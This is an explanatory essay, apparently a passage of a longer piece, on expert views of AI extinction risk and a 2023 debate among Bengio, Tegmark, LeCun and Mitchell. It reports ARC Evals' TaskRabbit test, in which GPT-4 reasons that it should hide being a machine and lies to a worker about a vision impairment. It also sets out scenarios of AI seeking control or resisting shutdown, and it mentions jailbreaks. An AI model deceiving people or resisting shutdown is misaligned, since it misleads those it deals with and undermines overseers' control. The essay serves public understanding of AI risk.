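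An answer of 5% may not always mean one in twenty. In one earlier experiment that Grace discusses, researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of extinction risk came out almost a million times lower. Grace replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%.

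A 2022 forecasting study that Grace and colleagues cite also produced lower numbers. AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. The questions had a deadline and did not include disempowerment, which may partly explain the lower numbers.

A newer survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), collected 4,260 responses in June and July 2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Because the question asked for only one worry, the 3% figure doesn't show how many researchers thought extinction was a real risk.

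But a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might still name AI fraud as their greatest worry because they think fraud is certain. O'Donovan and colleagues fairly object that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are, but their own question allowed only one worry, so it left out any others. Their survey also had a lower response rate. They sent 99,516 invitations and report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from about 4% of those invited.

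AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". The most recent evidence concerns policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The two surveys asked different questions, so the results only suggest that support for slowing down has risen.

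### Were the warnings marketing?

An essayist in the science magazine Undark wondered why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", since the people who built and sold AI were leading the call to worry about extinction. The essayist suggested that it was easier for them to discuss a hypothetical threat than to fix the harm their products were already doing. A warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Critics made the same charge in September 2026, when Hubinger gave his estimate a few weeks before Anthropic planned to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

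The suspicion is reasonable about chief executives, who gave up nothing and took on no obligations by signing the CAIS statement. But it doesn't explain why Hinton gave up his job at Google before speaking out, or why Bengio, a university professor, also signed. It doesn't explain the survey results either. The 5% median dates from 2016, before ChatGPT was released, and in 2023 the median was at least 5% among both university and industry researchers.

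Commercial interest could also be a reason not to sign. Meta gave away its models' weights, and strict rules about dangerous AI might have prevented that. This doesn't prove that Meta's leaders stayed off the list for business reasons, just as Altman's signature doesn't prove that he was advertising.

### Did they distract from present harms?

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the pause letter within days. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper, had described LLMs as systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without any reference to meaning. In their response, they argued that the harms of AI were already here, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They said these harms came from the decisions of people and companies, not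 from imaginary digital minds, and that talk of a future catastrophe distracted regulators from these problems.

The editors of *Nature* took a similar position in June 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on risk assessment, discusses their editorial. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had said when he released the CAIS statement that society needed to deal with both existential risks and immediate problems such as misinformation and malicious use.

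Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people can worry about both catastrophic risks and immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. In the first experiment, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely and how serious such outcomes would be, and in the third they gave all three ratings.

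The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as slightly more capable of immediate harm. The strongest support for the critics came from the second experiment, in which those readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

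This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make readers less concerned about ordinary risks, at least during the few minutes the experiments lasted. But Bender and her colleagues were mainly worried about regulators. Participants could rate every risk highly, but a legislative committee has limited time, and discussing extinction leaves less of it for data theft or working conditions.

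## What had the four debaters said before they met?

Bengio signed both the pause letter and the CAIS statement, but his main fear changed in the two months between them. When he signed the letter, he was mostly worried about what people would do with AI. By late May he had published a step-by-step argument that an AI system could cause a catastrophe on its own.

### How Bengio came to fear rogue AI

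Bengio explained his first signature in April 2023, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, but AI had accelerated unexpectedly. Machines could now pass for human in conversation, so somebody could use them to manipulate voters. ChatGPT had also intensified the competition between companies, which rewarded the least cautious. He thought it would be technically wrong to say that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and that the more likely danger was what malicious or careless people might do with it and its successors.

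He also distanced himself from long-termism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. He argued that risks become more uncertain the further away they are, and that nobody should set aside the harm AI does to people alive now.

Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which followed in May, begins with two hypotheses:

1. Human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because the brain is itself a biological machine.
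2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet.

From these he drew three claims:

1. People could build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals. Developers already train goal-directed systems, though less capable ones.
2. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity.
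3. People could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they learned how to build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to guarantee alignment.

The second claim follows almost directly from Bengio's definition of a rogue AI as one that *could* do catastrophic harm. The third is only that such a system could exist, so a disaster would still require somebody to build one.

Bengio argued that the fastest way for a rogue AI to arise is for somebody to build one on purpose. A few people want to kill as many others as possible but mostly lack the means. A nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of money and expertise and destroys one city, whereas anyone with the right hardware might be able to use a published recipe for a rogue AI. The safeguards of the time did not reassure him, because users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months.

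Bengio thought a rogue AI could also come from people who meant no harm. Like Hinton, he thought an AI might seek control as a subgoal, and he added survival as another. In his example, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a deadly virus because humans are the main obstacle and the instructions didn't make clear what counted as harm. He compared this to companies. Society wants useful goods from them but tells them to maximise profit within the law. They look for loopholes or lobby to change the law, and a more capable system would find more loopholes.

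Bengio warned that competition would increase the risk by favouring the most powerful and autonomous systems. He suggested banning autonomy in systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought the safest AI would have no goals and would only try to understand the world.

### Tegmark's asteroid

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared AI to an approaching asteroid that half of all astronomers gave at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He argued that AI researchers had given a similar warning and that the world had responded with denial, mockery and resignation. The survey he relied on supports a weaker claim. The comparison is also flawed because AI, unlike an asteroid, arrives only if people build it. Tegmark drew some hope from this difference, writing that people were racing towards a cliff but could still slow down.

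Tegmark expected superintelligence soon after AGI, for a reason he took from the mathematician I. J. Good. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Tegmark thought this could cut the time AI takes to double in power from years to weeks or hours. He argued that designs much better than LLMs must exist, because Einstein's brain outperformed GPT-4 at physics after learning from far less data, on 12 watts of power. An AGI could look for those designs itself, so he didn't assume that developers would reach superintelligence by training ever larger LLMs.

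A superintelligence wouldn't have to hate people to drive them to extinction. People wiped out the West African black rhino because they had other uses for its habitat and horns.

Tegmark told The Hub that AI could cause human extinction in three ways. A rogue AI could relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals. Someone who wanted to commit mass murder could order an obedient superintelligence to do it. Or AI could outcompete people. Companies that kept human managers would lose to companies with AI managers, and the same would happen to armies and governments. Eventually people would be neither in control nor economically useful.

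This last route requires neither a malicious actor nor a sudden disaster. When Griffiths put a version of it to Mitchell, she replied that she saw no evidence that AI would soon be capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life. In that reply she disputed Tegmark's timing but not the mechanism he described.

### LeCun's turbojet

At a press event in Paris nine days before the debate, LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatened humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He regarded AI safety as an engineering problem, which he had compared with seatbelts in April and now compared with turbojets. He said that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, yet engineers later made them extremely reliable.

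Engineers make engines safer partly by studying failures, which only works if enough people survive them. LeCun's answer was that developers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in an isolated computer with an off switch, and improve them gradually. He told The Hub that AGI would not "just emerge", because people would have to build it deliberately. In his view, they wouldn't build it if they couldn't make it safe, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars in the 1950s.

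LeCun also rejected the idea that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He said that baboons and chimpanzees have that wish because they evolved in social hierarchies, but orangutans don't, and that the smartest humans are rarely the ones who want to lead. He argued that engineers could therefore build machines subservient to people.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever machine will naturally want power, but it doesn't answer Bengio, who argued that a machine might seek control because it is useful, not because the machine enjoys it. A system with no social instincts might still resist being switched off in order to finish its task. To rule this out, LeCun needed a way to give a machine only safe goals. He believed he had a design that would work, but he hadn't built it and admitted he didn't know whether it would.

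He also conceded more about existing AI than his reputation suggested, telling Griffiths that LLMs such as those behind ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if developers scaled them up. This didn't worry him, because he didn't think scaling would produce human-level intelligence. He bet that these models would disappear within five years and that more controllable systems able to reason and plan would replace them. His confidence therefore depended on the industry abandoning LLMs, which it was spending billions to scale up.

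### Mitchell and the CAPTCHA

Mitchell debated Stuart Russell on the Munk Debates podcast in 2021, on the motion that "the quest for true AI" was one of the great existential risks of the time (Munk Debates, *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*). Russell used the story of King Midas, who turned everything he touched to gold, to illustrate the danger of a machine that gives people exactly what they ask for (Computing Community Consortium). Mitchell replied that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant even when their instructions were incomplete (*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*).

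LLMs have since become good at working out what people mean, which partly supports her. But a machine can understand what people want without doing it, much as a company's lawyers can understand the purpose of a law while looking for a way around it.

By June 2023 Mitchell's case rested mainly on what AI lacked. She told The Hub that AI systems have no agency or desires and are tools that people use. They learn passively from text, while people learn from babyhood by acting on the world, and much of what people know never gets written down. She thought AI could spread disinformation, magnify bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but that none of this was existential. Deliberate misuse was the only plausible route to a catastrophe. Even there she didn't believe that AI would give people a new way to destroy humanity, because institutions and technologies protect society in many layers. (Complex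 systems are fragile as well as resilient, as she acknowledged, so this argument needs evidence about which quality would win.)

Mitchell's main example of hype was a story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, and had lied about being human. She said that a person had guided the model with prompts, suggested hiring the worker and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 couldn't use the web.

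*The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' own record of the test, confirms much of this. The researchers told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire someone to open an account for it at a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a false name, a debit card and a login for TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. A researcher carried out the model's commands in a browser and described the results to it.

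But GPT-4 chose most of the steps. It wrote the job advertisement, offered $20, picked a worker and gave the instructions. After the worker opened the account, another CAPTCHA blocked the login. The model proposed giving the puzzle to a copy of itself, so the researcher replaced that proposal with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then messaged the worker for help.

The worker then asked, jokingly, whether GPT-4 was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should hide this and make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The researchers had given the model a false name but had not prompted it to lie. The scheme failed because the CAPTCHA expired before the model could enter the answer.

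Mitchell was right that newspaper readers had heard too little about the humans involved, but she overcorrected by leaving out the part the model did without help.

### Where they disagreed

| | When might superhuman AI arrive? | Would it be dangerous by default? | What about misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Perhaps in three years, perhaps in 30 | Quite possibly, because nobody has solved alignment | Almost certain once powerful AI is widely available |
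| Tegmark | Possibly within a year or two, as others forecast | Yes, with almost any open-ended goal | One of three routes to extinction |
| LeCun | Not for many years | No, because engineers will make it safe | A real danger, but defenders will have better AI |
| Mitchell | Not in the near future | No, because AI has no desires | The only plausible route, but society can withstand it |

The debaters disagreed only partly about when superhuman AI would arrive. Bengio told The Hub that he would worry even if it were 20 years away, because governments had spent decades doing little about climate change. LeCun also expected machines to surpass people eventually, but he and Bengio disagreed about whether engineers would know how to control such machines when they arrived. Timing matters more to Mitchell's argument, because much of it is about the limits of existing systems, and she said she couldn't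 possibly predict AI 500 years ahead.

All four accepted that people would misuse AI. What divided them was whether anyone could stop the misuse before it became a catastrophe.

### Could good AI stop bad AI?

LeCun thought well-meaning people would have more powerful AI than criminals because they are far more numerous and better funded. He pointed out that social media companies already relied heavily on AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

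This exposed a gap in Bengio's May essay. He had argued that somebody could build a rogue AI and that it would be smarter than any human, but he had not shown that it could defeat humans who had powerful AI of their own. A reader made the same objection under the Center for AI Safety's summary of the essay, and called it the most common one among sceptics who accepted that AGI was possible.

Bengio filled the gap two days after the debate, in *FAQ on catastrophic AI risks* (2023). He asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that regulation didn't change:

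- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, somebody will deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** if so, somebody's instructions will make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** even if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

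The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. If, for illustration, A, B and C each have a probability of 50%, the risk of catastrophe is about 4% when defences work 90% of the time and about 19% when they work half the time. People who agree about everything else can therefore reach very different estimates of the risk because they disagree about how often defences work. LeCun could fairly object that D counts only existing defences, whereas he was talking about future ones.

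Bengio agreed that good AI could help fight rogue AI, but he argued that defenders would first need safe, aligned AI. LeCun had called existing LLMs unsafe, so by his own account nobody had yet built the AI that defenders would need. Bengio worried most that one group might find an improvement that suddenly put its system far ahead of all the others, leaving defenders with nothing comparable.

Bengio returned to the point a year later in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He wrote that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that an AI will behave well, and that an attacker can choose a weapon that is hard to defend against. His main example was a biological weapon, which an attacker can prepare in secret and release all at once while the defenders are still looking for a cure. Human armies mostly avoid such weapons because the weapons could infect their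 own side, but that risk would not deter a rogue AI.

Content moderation is a poor guide to that kind of attack because a website can miss some propaganda and carry on, while missing one engineered plague could be disastrous. Bengio's reply refutes the idea that the larger side must win, but it doesn't show that the attackers would win, and he has never said it does. In later comments to a US government advisory committee, he asked for massive investment in classified research on countermeasures to rogue AI, which would make little sense if he thought defence was hopeless.

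### How their predictions have held up

LeCun's bet runs until June 2028. Models can now reason and plan much better than GPT-4 could, as he expected, but developers have mostly achieved this by giving LLMs further training and tools, not by replacing them. He would need a rapid change in the next 18 months to win. He still thinks LLMs are the wrong path to human-level intelligence, and in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to build systems that can understand the physical world.

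He had also told Griffiths that it was hard to get the best AI systems to run for an hour without crashing. In late 2026, leading models work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks. They operate browsers and computers themselves, whereas the researcher had to click the buttons for GPT-4. Mitchell can still say that they have no desires and that people usually set their goals. But Bengio's argument requires only a system that pursues goals, and he had warned in May 2023 that developers could easily turn LLMs into such systems. He wanted governments to ban this, but developers have since done it on a large scale.

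Mitchell has continued to challenge exaggerated claims about AI. In a public conversation at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, which they published as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, she described asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It produced a picture with an elephant, along with a message that there wasn't one. Narayanan explained that a separate program had drawn the picture and the chatbot had no access to it.

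The shortest forecasts that Tegmark cited have failed. He told Griffiths that it was "complete nonsense" to call these early days, because many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years or even one. Those dates passed in June 2024 and June 2025, and AI now surpasses experts at some tasks but not all. Tegmark used these forecasts by other people to argue that society couldn't safely wait. By August 2025 he was saying that humanity was two years away from something it could lose control over, according to *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025). That is a slightly different prediction, with a deadline of August 2027.

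In his FAQ, Bengio put a 95% probability on superhuman intelligence arriving in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Before ChatGPT, he had expected it to take 20 to 100 years.

Bengio has since worked on the goal-free AI he proposed in 2023, which he calls Scientist AI. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he suggested using it to monitor AI agents and block dangerous actions. In May 2026, he said in 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. On 8 October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, in which he urged safety-minded employees to resign too.
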